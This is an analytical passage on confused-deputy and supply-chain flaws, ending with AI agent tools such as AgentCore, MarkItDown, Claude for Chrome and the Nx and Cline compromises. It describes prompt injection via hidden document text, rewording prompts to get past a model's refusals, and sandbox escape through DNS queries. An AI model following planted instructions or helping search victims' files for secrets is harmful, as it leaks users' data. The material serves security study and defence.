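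Some attacks also remained possible. A reply does not reduce the permissions of the app that receives it, so a malicious reply can still steer a privileged app. A deputy can store a request and carry it out later with full permissions, or pass on private data it collected earlier. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* adds that apps can communicate through local network connections or shared files, outside the messaging layer that such defences monitor. It proposes enforcing protection in the operating system's kernel as well.

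### Updaters and installers on macOS and Windows

On a Mac, an application that occasionally needs full control of the machine can install a privileged helper tool. This is a small program that runs as root, the account with the most authority, and takes requests from the application. The application can then run with ordinary permissions, but this is safe only if the helper can tell its own application from other programs on the machine.

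Cisco Talos, a security research group, disclosed 13 vulnerabilities in the helper of CleanMyMac X, a program that frees disk space. In most of them, the helper failed to check which application was calling, so any program on the machine could ask it to delete files, erase logs or remove startup items. Cisco Talos' *Talos Vulnerability Report* (2019) on one of the deletion flaws describes almost the same failure as in Hardy's compiler, because the caller named a file and the helper deleted it with root's authority. This is a simple case of a confused deputy, since the helper did what its developers had written it to do, but for a caller they had not intended to serve.

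The vendor, MacPaw, released a patch about seven weeks after Cisco Talos reported the deletion flaw. Talos then found that upgrading left the vulnerable helper on machines that already had it, so their users remained exposed. Because a privileged helper can outlast the application version that installed it, a complete fix has to replace or remove the old copy.

Sparkle, which many Mac applications use to update themselves, had a similar problem with a more serious effect. CERT Polska (2025) reported that Sparkle's installation helper did not authenticate the programs that connected to it. If another application had started the helper as root, an unprivileged local program could, with the right timing, make the helper install a malicious package and gain root privileges. Sparkle's download service also did not validate its callers, so a caller could make it copy private files using permissions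 that the user had granted to the application.

According to the release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *github sparkle-project/Sparkle 2.7.2*, the repair tightened the policy on which operations a caller may request. A later note directs developers to version 2.7.3 instead, because it fixes a possible crash that the repair introduced.

Another flaw came to light in May 2026. OSV's *Sparkle's AppInstaller post-stage-1 XPC listener accepts unvalidated connections* explains that the installer checked a caller's code signature, which identifies a program's developer, only until the first stage of installation was complete. After that, any local program could connect and supply false update details, which other applications would display as genuine. The legitimate version was still installed, so the effect was limited to misleading information. Sparkle lists a fix in version 2.9.4. The flaws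 from both years fit the confused deputy pattern, although in 2026 the caller controlled only what the installer reported.

Apple's tools did not always make this check easy. In *Outgoing XPC message goes through to untrusted Peer*, Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support, writes that the server usually authenticates the client. When a developer asked how to do this with Apple's newer Swift programming interface, Quinn (2025) replied in *Confused by new Swift XPC API's xpc_listener_t and xpc_session_t types* that the versions of macOS then available did not support it. macOS 26 added support.

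The Windows case is less clear-cut. Windows Installer, the standard Windows service for installing software, usually requires administrator rights to add or remove a program. Baer explains in *Microsoft Windows MSI Installer* that an ordinary user could still start a repair of an installed program, and that parts of the repair could run as SYSTEM, an account with very extensive rights. In some software packages, the repair opened a window on the user's screen that ran with SYSTEM's rights. A user who managed to operate that window could take control of the machine.

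Baer, a researcher at the security company SEC Consult, reported the problem to Microsoft, which assigned it the identifier CVE-2024-38014 and released a fix in September 2024. GCVE's *Windows Installer Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2024) records that attackers were actively exploiting it. In *Micropatches for Windows Installer Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability (CVE-2024-38014)*, Kolsek (2024) describes it as an addition to several Windows Installer flaws that researchers had found over the previous few years.

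The first part of this case resembles a confused deputy, because the installer used SYSTEM's authority at the request of a user who lacked it. But Microsoft meant to let ordinary users request repairs, and the package's author, not the user, chose the steps. The harm came from a step that gave the user direct control of a privileged program, after which the user no longer needed the installer. The case is best classed as a leak of authority from a deputy that otherwise worked as intended.

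With Microsoft's fix, a repair that needs elevated rights displays a prompt and stops unless someone with those rights approves. Baer advises package developers to run elevated repair steps without a visible window, or to disable repairs.

Baer also describes a package that was vulnerable only during installation, so ordinary users normally could not have exploited the flaw. But the company's software portal let any user request the installation, and SEC Consult exploited the flaw through it. The portal gave users access to a second privileged helper that they could not have called directly.

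### ImageMagick and the images that named other files

ImageMagick is software that converts and edits images, and many websites use it to process pictures that visitors upload. In May 2016 researchers disclosed five flaws in it, known as ImageTragick. According to the Debian advisory *imagemagick security update* (Bello, 2016), someone who controlled an image could use the authority of the account running the software to execute code, send network requests, and delete, move or read files on the server. A visitor who was only allowed to upload pictures could therefore act with the authority of the web service.

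The most serious flaw, which allowed code execution, was mainly a failure of input handling. ImageMagick passes some work to other programs by building a command, and it inserted text from the image into that command without filtering it properly, so part of the text could run as a separate command. The CERT Coordination Center's *ImageMagick does not properly validate input before processing images using a delegate* (2016) classifies this as improper input validation. ImageMagick's developers had never meant an image to supply commands, and correct filtering would have removed the problem without any check on who had uploaded the image.

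The other four flaws had a different cause. Some image formats can include outside material by giving a file name or web address, and ImageTragick's *ImageMagick Is On Fire* traces all four flaws to this feature. ImageMagick was a confused deputy in these cases because it used the server's authority to act on a file named in the image, and the operating system checked only whether the server's account had access. Bello attributes all five flaws to a failure to sanitize untrusted input, but a well-formed name can still refer to a file that the uploader should not reach.

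ImageMagick had no more authority than the web service that called it, so checking the caller would not have helped. The less privileged client was the visitor using the web service.

The developers first patched the code-execution flaw on 30 April 2016, but learned the next day that the patch could be bypassed. The flaw was publicly disclosed on 3 May, when attackers were already exploiting it. Debian's fix disabled several risky formats and the indirect reading of files, removed one decoder, and accepted some other formats only if the file name explicitly specified them. These restrictions left fewer ways for an image to refer to other resources.

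ImageMagick still leaves much of this choice to whoever runs it. According to its *Security Policy*, ImageMagick is "intentionally open by default" because its developers expect people to run it in an isolated environment. They supply four policies, from "open" to "websafe", and recommend stricter rules for less trusted images. The "websafe" policy limits reading and writing to three common image formats.

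Rules based on names have continued to miss cases. JuliaLang's *ImageMagick's Security Policy Bypass through config/policy-secure.xml* describes a gap in the supplied "secure" policy, which was meant to block a program's standard input and output but missed another way of naming them. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-56377* describes another flaw, which let attackers bypass restrictions on file locations and create or truncate files elsewhere. Red Hat rates its impact as low and advises using the operating system to confine where ImageMagick can write. Hardy had a similar problem with rules about file names.

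### Build servers that hold secrets

A build server often needs valuable credentials because it may publish the program as well as compile and test it. It may also process code from strangers. On GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, anyone can copy a public project, change the copy and propose the changes in a pull request. The project's workflows, automated jobs on GitHub's build service, can then test the changes before a maintainer has read them.

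According to GitHub's documentation, when the ordinary `pull_request` trigger starts a workflow for a proposal from an outside copy of a project, the workflow receives none of the project's stored secrets, and its access token can only read the project. The `pull_request_target` trigger instead runs the workflow in the context of the original project, where it can use the secrets and may receive a token that can make changes. GitHub provides this trigger for tasks such as labelling or commenting on proposals, and tells developers not to use it to build or run the proposed code.

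Compiling or testing code usually means running parts of it, so when a project builds a contributor's code in a privileged workflow, that code can act with the project's authority. GitHub checks only the workflow's permissions, while the contributor decides what the code does. This makes the workflow a confused deputy, and a severe case, because the contributor can supply a whole program instead of a single file name. The contributor's code is also a Trojan horse. A build workflow played a part in the compromise of the coding agent Cline.

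GitHub's guidance also covers input-handling flaws in workflows. The title of a proposal comes from an outsider, and a workflow that inserts it directly into a command can run part of it, much as ImageMagick did with text from an image. GitHub recommends passing such text as a separate value. This prevents the title from being run as a command, but it doesn't protect a workflow that deliberately runs the contributor's code with the project's secrets.

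GitHub's security researchers recommend two workflows for projects that need both tests and privileged follow-up work. The first runs an outsider's code without access to secrets and saves the results. The second has the necessary permissions, but it must treat those results as untrusted data and never execute them, because a malicious contributor can still control what the first workflow saves.

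### How far the reports can be counted

Public vulnerability records use categories that often obscure what these cases have in common:

| Case | Description in the public record | Result of the three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparkle, 2025 | Incorrect authorization | Confused deputy |
| Sparkle, 2026 | Missing authentication; confused deputy | Confused deputy with limited effect |
| Windows Installer, 2024 | Improper privilege management | Leak of authority from a deputy |
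| ImageMagick, code execution | Improper input validation | Input-handling flaw |
| ImageMagick, other four flaws | Unsanitized input | Confused deputies |

A search of these records for the confused-deputy category would find only the mildest case. A count based on official labels would therefore be too low, and correcting it would require reading the individual reports.

Even if every report were labeled correctly, the reports would not show what share of installers or converters has these failures. Researchers choose which programs to inspect, and they rarely publish an advisory about a helper that checks its callers correctly. The reports do show that the failures can occur in widely used software and that they recur, sometimes in the same program after a repair.

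Felt and colleagues come closer because they chose their apps before looking for flaws. But their 37% measures exposure, not vulnerability, and it comes from popular apps on one version of Android in 2010. Five of the 16 apps preinstalled on those phones were vulnerable, which is a minimum for that software and weak evidence about other kinds of helper.

### What each repair can do

Checking the caller's identity suits a helper that should serve only one application, like those in CleanMyMac X and Sparkle. The helper has to check the caller on every connection, as the 2026 flaw in Sparkle showed. Even then, the check does not protect against a legitimate caller that passes on someone else's choice. If an agent is an approved client of an installer, a request it makes because of planted text still passes the check, because the request comes from an approved program.

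Dropping to the caller's permissions handles that case only if the system can determine whose permissions to use. GitHub's ordinary trigger does a simple version of this by withholding the project's secrets from workflows that test outside contributions, which works well because tests rarely need them. But an installer that dropped to its client's permissions could not install anything for the whole machine.

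Isolation limits what a helper can reach, whoever sends the request, so it helps against input-handling flaws as well as confused deputies. Pillow, another image library, uses an outside program called Ghostscript to open one type of file. If users must be able to submit such files, Pillow's developers recommend running Ghostscript in a sandbox with no network access and no sensitive files. A sandbox still has to contain the files the helper works on, so one that processes many people's images could expose one person's image to another. A sandbox also cannot separate an installer from the parts of the machine the installer is supposed to change.

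A web service could follow Hardy's proposal by passing a converter open files instead of file names. The service would open the uploaded image and an empty output file, then give the converter access to only those two files. The converter then couldn't open a file whose name was hidden in the image. Existing converters would need changes, since they also open fonts, settings and other programs by name.

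This method works only if the client already has access to what it passes. It therefore suits converters better than installers, because a converter's client can usually open both files, while an installer's client often cannot write to the destination. When it cannot, someone still has to decide whether the client may have the software installed. Microsoft's fix for Windows Installer gives that decision to a person with administrator rights.

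## Disclosed flaws in the helpers that agents use

AI agents call installers and converters much like these, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers disclosed flaws in several of them. Most of the mistakes are familiar, but the caller is now a language model, which may take a package name or web address from a stranger's page or project and pass it to the helper. Vendors and researchers often agreed on what a helper did but disagreed about who should have prevented it.

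### A package name that became a command

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for building and operating agents. The platform's Code Interpreter is a sandbox where agents run code. AWS also publishes a software development kit for the platform, which includes `install_packages()`, a function that adds Python packages to the sandbox.

The function inserted a package name into an installation command, which a shell (a program that carries out typed commands) then ran in the sandbox. Shells give some characters a special meaning, so a specially written name could change what the command did. AWS's June advisory, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), attributes the flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden characters and focuses on names that contained installer options. One option could make the installer fetch packages from an outsider's server, and another could expose files in the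 sandbox. Smith's *A Package Name Was All It Took* (2026) describes a more direct result, in which the shell ran a command hidden in the name.

AWS had already released a fix in April, in version 1.6.1. It replaced the list of forbidden characters with a pattern that every name had to match, but the pattern left one optional part of the name almost unrestricted. Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust, who had reported the original flaw, found that a command in that part could still get through. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) covers this second flaw. AWS fixed it in July, in version 1.18.1, so even the newest version was vulnerable when AWS published its June advisory.

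Version 1.18.1 quotes each name, and Smith adds that it also tightens the pattern. Both changes are necessary. Quoting makes the shell read a name as plain text instead of running part of it, but an installer still treats a quoted option as an option, so the pattern has to reject options.

The sandbox's isolation held throughout, so the damage depended on what the customer had connected to it. A customer can attach an execution role, which is a set of permissions for AWS services, and code in the sandbox can then obtain temporary credentials for that role. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists three conditions for the theft of credentials: a vulnerable version of the kit, a package name that an attacker could influence, and an interpreter with a role attached. BeyondTrust notes that an interpreter without a role has no credentials to expose.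 Stolen credentials would give the thief the role's permissions, which could range from reading one storage folder to accessing much of a company's account.

The case only partly fits the confused deputy pattern. A name that runs as a command is an input-handling flaw, like the most serious of the ImageMagick flaws. The hidden options are closer to a confused deputy, because the installer did what those options are for, using the sandbox's network access and files on a target someone else had picked. The public record reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) classifies the second flaw as argument injection, the category for smuggled-in options, and separately lists its impact as running operating-system commands.

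The two flaws mattered for people who could influence only the package name. According to Mascellino, these could be users who supply package names, people who write content that an agent processes, or people who write the dependency files that list the packages an untrusted project needs. Coding agents regularly install packages from such files when they open an unfamiliar project. An agent that may run any code in the sandbox gained nothing from either flaw, since it could already obtain the role's credentials.

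In its June advisory, AWS told customers who could not upgrade to allow only a fixed list of approved packages. In its July advisory, it told them not to pass untrusted or model-generated input to the function, or, if they had to accept varying names, to check them against strict naming rules. The June advice is safer because a correctly formed name can still belong to a malicious package, whose install script would run in the sandbox with the same access to the role. The July advice also fits poorly with the function's purpose, because in an agent's work the model often chooses which package to install.

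### Who may use an interpreter's role

Even without a flaw in the installer, a role attached to an interpreter can give callers more authority than their own. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* explains that AWS checks whether a caller may use the interpreter, then runs the caller's code with the interpreter's role. Other programs and employees with permission can also call the interpreter, though AWS presents it as a tool for agents. A caller without access to a company's stored files can read them through an interpreter whose role has access.

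As with a package proxy, whether this makes the interpreter a confused deputy depends on what its operator intended. It is one if the customer attached the role for one agent's work but gave a wider group permission to call the interpreter.

AWS offers a restricted network mode that it described as providing "complete isolation with no external network access". Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that a researcher obtained a role's credentials in this mode and used them outside the sandbox to reach services that the sandbox itself could not. The researcher easily bypassed an AWS filter that refused code containing certain text. Like the installer's list of forbidden characters, the filter checked how a request was written, not what it would do.

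AWS replied that access to the credentials was expected behaviour. Under its shared responsibility model, which divides security duties between AWS and its customers, customers must configure the roles and avoid excessive permissions. This position is reasonable because code in the sandbox needs credentials to do any permitted work in other services, and AWS cannot know which files a company's agent should be able to read. AWS did add a documentation page explaining the risk.

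Sonrai Security had already pointed out that AgentCore resources lacked the most suitable control, a policy listing who may use them, which many other AWS resources accept. A company could block unwanted callers centrally only through an organisation-wide policy, which an ordinary developer usually cannot change. AWS also did not log calls to the interpreter by default. Customers could reasonably be responsible for choosing who may use a role, but AWS decided how hard that choice would be to enforce.

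BeyondTrust found the same arrangement in three other parts of AgentCore, including the runtime, where customers' agents run. In the runtime, anyone with a single permission can run commands with full control of the agent's virtual machine. These commands do not pass through the agent or the model, so instructions to the model and filters on its output cannot stop them. AWS recommends withholding the permission from anyone who does not need to run commands directly, but its ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes it. The runtime also requires a role, so customers can narrow the role but cannot omit it.

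AWS was more clearly responsible for the network restrictions. BeyondTrust (2026) reported in March that the restricted mode still allowed DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into network addresses, and that an attacker could use them to communicate with code in the sandbox. No choice of role would have closed that channel. AWS took further steps after the public disclosure, and by late April data could no longer leave through DNS queries.

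Narrow roles are still important because an attacker can use one agent's credentials to compromise others. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) describes another AgentCore attack chain, in which one malicious prompt could let an attacker steal credentials and compromise other agents in the same account and region.

### A converter that fetched any address

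Microsoft's MarkItDown converts documents and web pages into Markdown, a simple text format that suits language models. Its MCP server lets an agent request a conversion by supplying an address. The server used its own network access to fetch whatever the address identified. This type of flaw is called server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which a caller that cannot reach an internal service gets a server that can reach it to make the request.

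The security company BlueRock demonstrated the problem in January 2026 on a machine in Amazon's cloud. According to OpenClawAI, the researchers made the converter contact the machine's internal metadata service, which supplies cloud credentials to programs running there. The older version of that service answers any ordinary request from the machine, so it answered the converter regardless of who had supplied the address. This is a plain confused deputy, because the caller chose the target of a request made with the converter's authority.

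The damage depended on whether the operator had given the machine a cloud role with valuable permissions and whether its metadata service would answer a simple request without a token. Amazon's newer version of the service requires a program to obtain a token first, which makes such attacks harder, but Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* notes that most AWS machines still relied on the older version.

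Microsoft investigated and concluded that the scenario did not pose a significant risk to its customers. In a statement to the news site Dark Reading, quoted by Petri, it reasoned that a user would have to deliberately use the feature outside its "intended design and normal usage patterns".

Microsoft had received a related report a month earlier. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* describes how the same server, when given the address of a local file, returned its contents even though the file was supposed to be restricted. Microsoft answered that the server was "working as designed" and ran with the same privileges as the user who started it.

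That answer works for a developer who starts the converter on a laptop and chooses every address, because the converter then has no authority that the developer lacks. It works less well when an agent chooses the addresses, because planted text can influence the choice. The developer may be allowed to read a private file but not want a stranger's web page to cause the agent to read it. The answer fails altogether if a company runs one converter as a shared service, because the user who started the server and the client who calls it are different parties. Whether the program is a confused deputy can therefore depend on how it is installed.

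In a draft on MCP security for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Mohiuddin rejects the assumption that calls come from a trusted party with vetted inputs. A model's reasoning produces the values in a tool call, so anyone who influences what the model reads can influence those values. The draft therefore requires servers to treat every value in a tool call as untrusted. This requirement would make Microsoft's distinction between normal and deliberate misuse much less important, because a tool call can be manipulated without the user intending anything unusual. But the draft is a proposal and does not bind Microsoft.

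Microsoft treated another of its servers differently. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26118* (2026) records an SSRF flaw in the Azure MCP Server, which connects agents to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft acknowledged that an authorized attacker could use the flaw to gain privileges over a network, and released fixes. The difference can be defended, since a server built for cloud accounts is more likely to have valuable credentials than a document converter on a laptop. But that defense relies on an assumption about where people run MarkItDown, rather than on how the software handles an address.

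OffSeq's *CVE-2025-5276* describes mcp-markdownify-server, which, like MarkItDown, converts web pages and fetches addresses that a caller supplies. The server has a vulnerability record with a high severity rating for behaviour very close to what Microsoft considered acceptable in MarkItDown.

Such flaws can be fixed without removing the feature. Bishop Fox describes an MCP server for Atlassian's Confluence, a system for sharing documents, that had an SSRF flaw and by default accepted unauthenticated connections from anyone on the same network. Researchers combined the SSRF flaw with another to run code on a developer's machine. The maintainers then limited the domains the server would contact. This restriction suits a server that connects to one company's document system, but it would be a poor fit for a general web converter, whose users want pages from anywhere. Such a converter could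 still refuse internal addresses.

Small projects also use the "local tool" argument. When OX Security reported a flaw in Archon OS, the Archon team replied that the software was "meant to just be a local app right now" and that they knew of such problems and had them in mind for when they would support deployments. By contrast, the maintainer of a server that lets agents control Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, reported a patch about eleven weeks after first contact.

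### A click that nobody made

In July 2026, researchers published several attacks on agents within about ten days. The one that best fits the confused deputy pattern involves Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude work in a user's web browser. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the company Manifold Security found that another installed extension could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

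The assistant has nine built-in tasks and waits for the user to click before it runs one. It checked only that a click had occurred, not that a person had made it, so another extension could choose a task and start it with an artificial click. The task would then run with the authority of the user's logged-in accounts.

The other extension only chose among actions that Anthropic's developers had already written, so it did not have to supply a file name, an address or any instructions to the model. This resembles the implicit designation that Rajani and colleagues studied, which capabilities do not prevent. The assistant has to check who made the choice, for instance by ignoring clicks that a program generated.

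Manifold rated the flaw high severity in the default configuration and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which the reading happened silently. Asking for approval gives the user a chance to notice a task they did not start, but it protects less well than checking the click, because a user who approves many routine actions may approve this one too.

Coding agents face a similar problem when a trusted tool works on an unfamiliar project, as the AgentCore installer would when given a stranger's dependency file. The security company Cyata found flaws in Anthropic's Git MCP server, which lets agents work with the history and files of software projects. Anthropic fixed them, but Petri warns that developers use this server as a model and may have copied the flaws into other servers, where Anthropic's fix would not remove them.

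### Putting the check in the tool

When a vendor leaves protection to customers, the quickest measure for many is to tell the model what it must not do. The security company Quarkslab tested this with a mock medical assistant it had built to be vulnerable. The assistant ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, and could call a tool that took a patient number and returned that patient's history without checking who was logged in.

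A logged-in patient could obtain another patient's history by asking. After the researchers told the assistant it could access only the current patient's records, the same request failed. But the assistant complied when they gave it a document with hidden text asking for the other patient's history. Newer models may resist that document, though the tool would still return any patient's records if a model requested them.

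Quarkslab offers two repairs. The tool can compare the requested patient number with the logged-in user, or it can stop accepting a patient number and always return the logged-in user's history, so the model can't choose whose history to retrieve. Either repair blocked the attack without any change to the model, but the demonstration was small and used a flaw that Quarkslab had designed.

Few helpers can remove the choice entirely. An installer must be told which package to install, and a web converter needs an address. Their developers can still reject malformed values and restrict the possible targets, but the operator may be the only one who knows which packages a particular agent should install or which internal services it should reach. This is the strongest part of the vendors' argument about customer responsibility. It also means vendors need to give operators a place to record those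 limits, which AgentCore did not do for individual interpreters.

### What scores and surveys measure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker reaches it and what it affects. The ratings below rest on quite different assumptions, so they may not be directly comparable.

| Flaw | Rating | Assumptions behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
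| AgentCore installer, CVE-2026-16796 | 7.3 (CVSS 3.1) or 8.4 (CVSS 4.0) | Serious harm inside the sandbox, none to other systems |
| Azure MCP Server, CVE-2026-26118 | 8.8 (CVSS 3.1) | An attacker with low privileges, no action by a user, serious harm of every kind |
| Claude for Chrome | High or critical | Depends on whether the user requires approval for actions |

The scoring details in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3551* (2026) show that the AgentCore rating excludes damage to other systems. The theft of a role's credentials, which was the finder's main concern, can cause such damage. The rating was therefore too low for customers whose interpreter had a broad role, and probably too high for those with no role attached, who had much less to lose.

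A high score also does not mean an attack is likely. STAR Labs' *Azure MCP Server* (2026) lists the Azure flaw as unexploited and reports Microsoft's judgement that exploitation was "less likely". A separate statistical estimate from June put the chance of exploitation in the following 30 days at about 1%. In a badly configured installation, MarkItDown's behaviour, which Microsoft did not accept as a vulnerability, could do more harm than the Azure flaw.

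Surveys cover more programs than individual reports do, but they often count programs that could be vulnerable in some setup. BlueRock scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers after studying MarkItDown. CloudSEK reports that 36.7% of them were vulnerable to SSRF, while OpenClawAI says "potentially" vulnerable. The cautious wording is better because a scan of the software cannot determine where each operator runs it, what it can reach there, or whether another layer blocks the request. The figure corresponds to roughly 2,600 servers with a similar weakness, but it does not show how many of them expose credentials.

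The share of suspected flaws that are exploitable can be very small. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 public repositories of MCP server code, and only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities it identified were exploitable. That figure is a share of suspected flaws, whereas BlueRock's is a share of servers, so multiplying the two would be meaningless. Oliveira and Fiser's result is still a reason to distrust any count of flaws that were detected but not checked for exploitability.

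Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* reports OX Security's argument that a design choice in MCP itself exposes up to 200,000 servers to takeover. The figure is an upper limit on exposure, and nobody tested every server individually.

Individual disclosures are better evidence of how these flaws work. Garcia's reports show that a package name could run a command in the AgentCore sandbox and that the April fix did not prevent this. AWS confirmed both points by changing the software. Like the older reports, Garcia's do not show how common such flaws are. BeyondTrust, which sells privileged-access management products, chose to examine a prominent cloud platform several times, so AgentCore's long list of reported problems is partly due to the attention it received.

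## Package-registry attacks that reached or used AI agents

The AgentCore flaws let an outsider turn a package name into a command. Someone who controls a package doesn't need such a flaw, because installing a package can run its publisher's code. From August 2025 onwards, attackers repeatedly exploited this on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. (The standard installer for these packages is also called npm.) In some of these attacks, AI tools searched victims' files or gave outsiders a way to get a project's publishing credentials.

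### What happens during an installation

A developer or agent gives the installer a package name, sometimes with a version. The installer looks up the available versions in the registry and picks one that the project allows, often the newest. It does the same for every package that the first one depends on, and for their dependencies in turn, so one request can install hundreds of packages from people the developer has never heard of. A lock file records the exact versions chosen earlier and keeps later installations from moving to newer ones.

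The installer then downloads and unpacks the packages. Until July 2026, npm also ran their install scripts by default. Many of these scripts have an ordinary purpose, such as compiling part of a package for the machine it will run on.

An install script runs with the permissions of the account that started the installer. On a developer's computer, it can usually read the developer's files, use saved login credentials and connect to the internet, all without root access.

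Letting an agent install dependencies can let strangers' code run as the developer, even though the permission looks routine. Suppose an agent framework stops the agent from reading the developer's credentials but lets it run the installer without that restriction. A script in any package the agent requests can then read those credentials. The model can't review the script first, because the script runs before the installer returns its result.

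If planted text causes the agent to request a malicious package, the agent is a confused deputy for whoever wrote the text. If the agent instead requests the right package but an attacker has replaced its contents, the agent and the installer both do what the user wanted, and the package is a Trojan horse. A package name refers to whatever the registry currently holds under it, so a request that was once safe can become harmful.

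### Nx and the AI tools on its victims' machines

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published 19 malicious versions of Nx and related packages, according to *Nx Build "s1ngularity" Supply Chain Attack*. The malicious versions stayed on npm for four hours. Their install script searched the victim's machine for credentials and other sensitive data, then uploaded what it found to a public GitHub repository.

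The attackers had stolen Nx's publishing token. In *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner (2025) traces the theft to a workflow that checked the titles of proposed changes. The workflow ran with the project's own permissions and inserted the title directly into a command. Nx had also kept an old GitHub default that let workflows change the project's code. GitHub had tightened this default in February 2023, but only for new projects. With those permissions, the attackers got the publishing workflow to run their script, which took the token.

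The first failure was an input-handling flaw. The publishing workflow was then a confused deputy, because it used Nx's secret while running code that an outsider had chosen. On the victims' machines, the malicious package was a Trojan horse that used each victim's authority.

The install script also looked for three AI coding tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to search for sensitive files, running them in modes that skip the usual requests for approval. The tools had no more authority over the victim's files than the script did, so they were not privileged helpers in this attack. They helped the attacker because a model can recognise an interesting file that the malware's author did not think to list.

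The AI tools contributed little to the attack. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* examined data from more than a thousand victims. About half had at least one of the tools installed, and the tools led to stolen data in fewer than a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. The attackers reworded their request during the attack, and the refusals varied with the wording. Almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts failed because, by default, it could only reach files in its working folder. This limit applied whether or not the model recognised the request as malicious.

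Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI searches returned. The whole attack exposed more than 2,000, mostly through conventional code that copied tokens and settings from known places. The attackers published secrets from more than 1,700 users. They then used stolen GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts.

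Revoking the stolen credentials took longer than removing the packages. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories that exposed them. GitHub later revoked most of them, but over 40% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid when Wiz published its analysis.

Anyone who gained access to the Nx repository could publish to npm, which Strumpflohner calls a critical mistake. Nx replaced its publishing token with npm's trusted publishing, in which a project's build service proves its identity to the registry and receives a short-lived credential for each release. A person must now approve each release using two-factor authentication, and workflows for outside contributors need approval.

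The malicious versions lacked npm's signed record of which source code and build a package came from, but npm installed them anyway because the record was optional. The missing record helped Nx's engineers conclude that the packages had not come from their own pipeline. Nx added checks for the record to its own tools. One of those tools, a code editor extension, had exposed more users by automatically running the newest Nx release while the malicious versions were available.

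### Shai-Hulud, a worm that published as its victims

A few weeks later, a self-spreading worm known as Shai-Hulud attacked npm. The security company Socket disclosed it on 15 September 2025, according to CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). The worm searched infected machines for credentials. If it found a developer's npm credentials, it logged in to the registry as that developer, added itself to the developer's other packages and published them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025).

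CISA told organisations to replace all developer credentials immediately and to use only package versions released before 16 September. It also told them to search their internal package stores for infected copies. A package proxy can keep serving a malicious version after the public registry has removed it.

A second wave began on 24 November 2025 at PostHog, a product analytics company. The attackers got in through a workflow that used GitHub's privileged trigger for outside contributions. Based on the times ilert gives, malicious PostHog packages were available for a little over five hours. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* reports that the worm also hijacked 17 packages from Postman, which makes tools for testing web services, and that the last of these stayed up for about six hours.

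Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* reports that 99% of the worm's infections came from a script that ran before the package was installed. Only 23% of infections occurred on developers' own machines. Most of the others were on build servers, which install packages automatically with nobody watching. Two packages, one of them Postman's, accounted for more than 60% of infections.

An automated service copied a malicious PostHog release from npm to a registry for Java software, although Wiz saw no active spread of the worm on the Java side. The service was a carrier rather than a confused deputy, because it did its normal job on a package that its operators had no reason to suspect.

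Trigger.dev, which makes software for running background tasks, described an infection that began when an engineer trying out a new project ran a command to install its dependencies. The installation finished normally, and the company never established which package was responsible. Over the next 17 hours, an intruder used the engineer's GitHub account to copy the company's repositories 669 times. The following afternoon, the intruder overwrote 199 branches and closed 42 proposed changes in ten minutes. A colleague noticed the notifications, and the company removed the account about four minutes later. It restored every branch within seven hours.

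The engineer's laptop also had a private key in its trash folder that could help someone impersonate Trigger.dev's GitHub app, which could change code in customers' repositories. Trigger.dev replaced the key and found no evidence that anyone had used it, but could not rule out that someone had. Developers often cannot list all the authority a script would gain on their machine, so they cannot know what they are granting when they let an agent install packages there.

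The worm never reached Trigger.dev's own packages. The engineer had no publishing token on the laptop, and the company required two-factor authentication for publishing. Afterwards, Trigger.dev turned off install scripts everywhere, set a three-day wait before anyone could install a new release, and moved to trusted publishing.

Shai-Hulud was a Trojan horse that became an impersonator, judged by the three questions. The attackers chose the targets, and the worm used the victims' authority. GitHub and npm checked credentials that belonged to the victims. The workflow at PostHog was the only confused deputy in the known chain. None of these accounts describes an AI agent helping to spread the worm, but an agent told to install the same packages would have triggered the same scripts.

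### How an issue title led towards Cline's releases

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations by its maker's count. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read and responded to each new issue (a bug report or request on GitHub). Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands on the build machine.

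The workflow was only permitted to read the code and comment on issues. But Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that it shared a cache, a store of files kept to speed up later builds, with the workflow that published a new version every night. An outsider who took control of the first workflow through an issue could plant files in the cache. The nightly workflow would then run them while it held Cline's publishing credentials.

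The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) lists four further attempts to contact Cline before he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. When its engineers checked their work, the page they used showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. The day after Khan published, an anonymous correspondent told him they had working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every earlier token.

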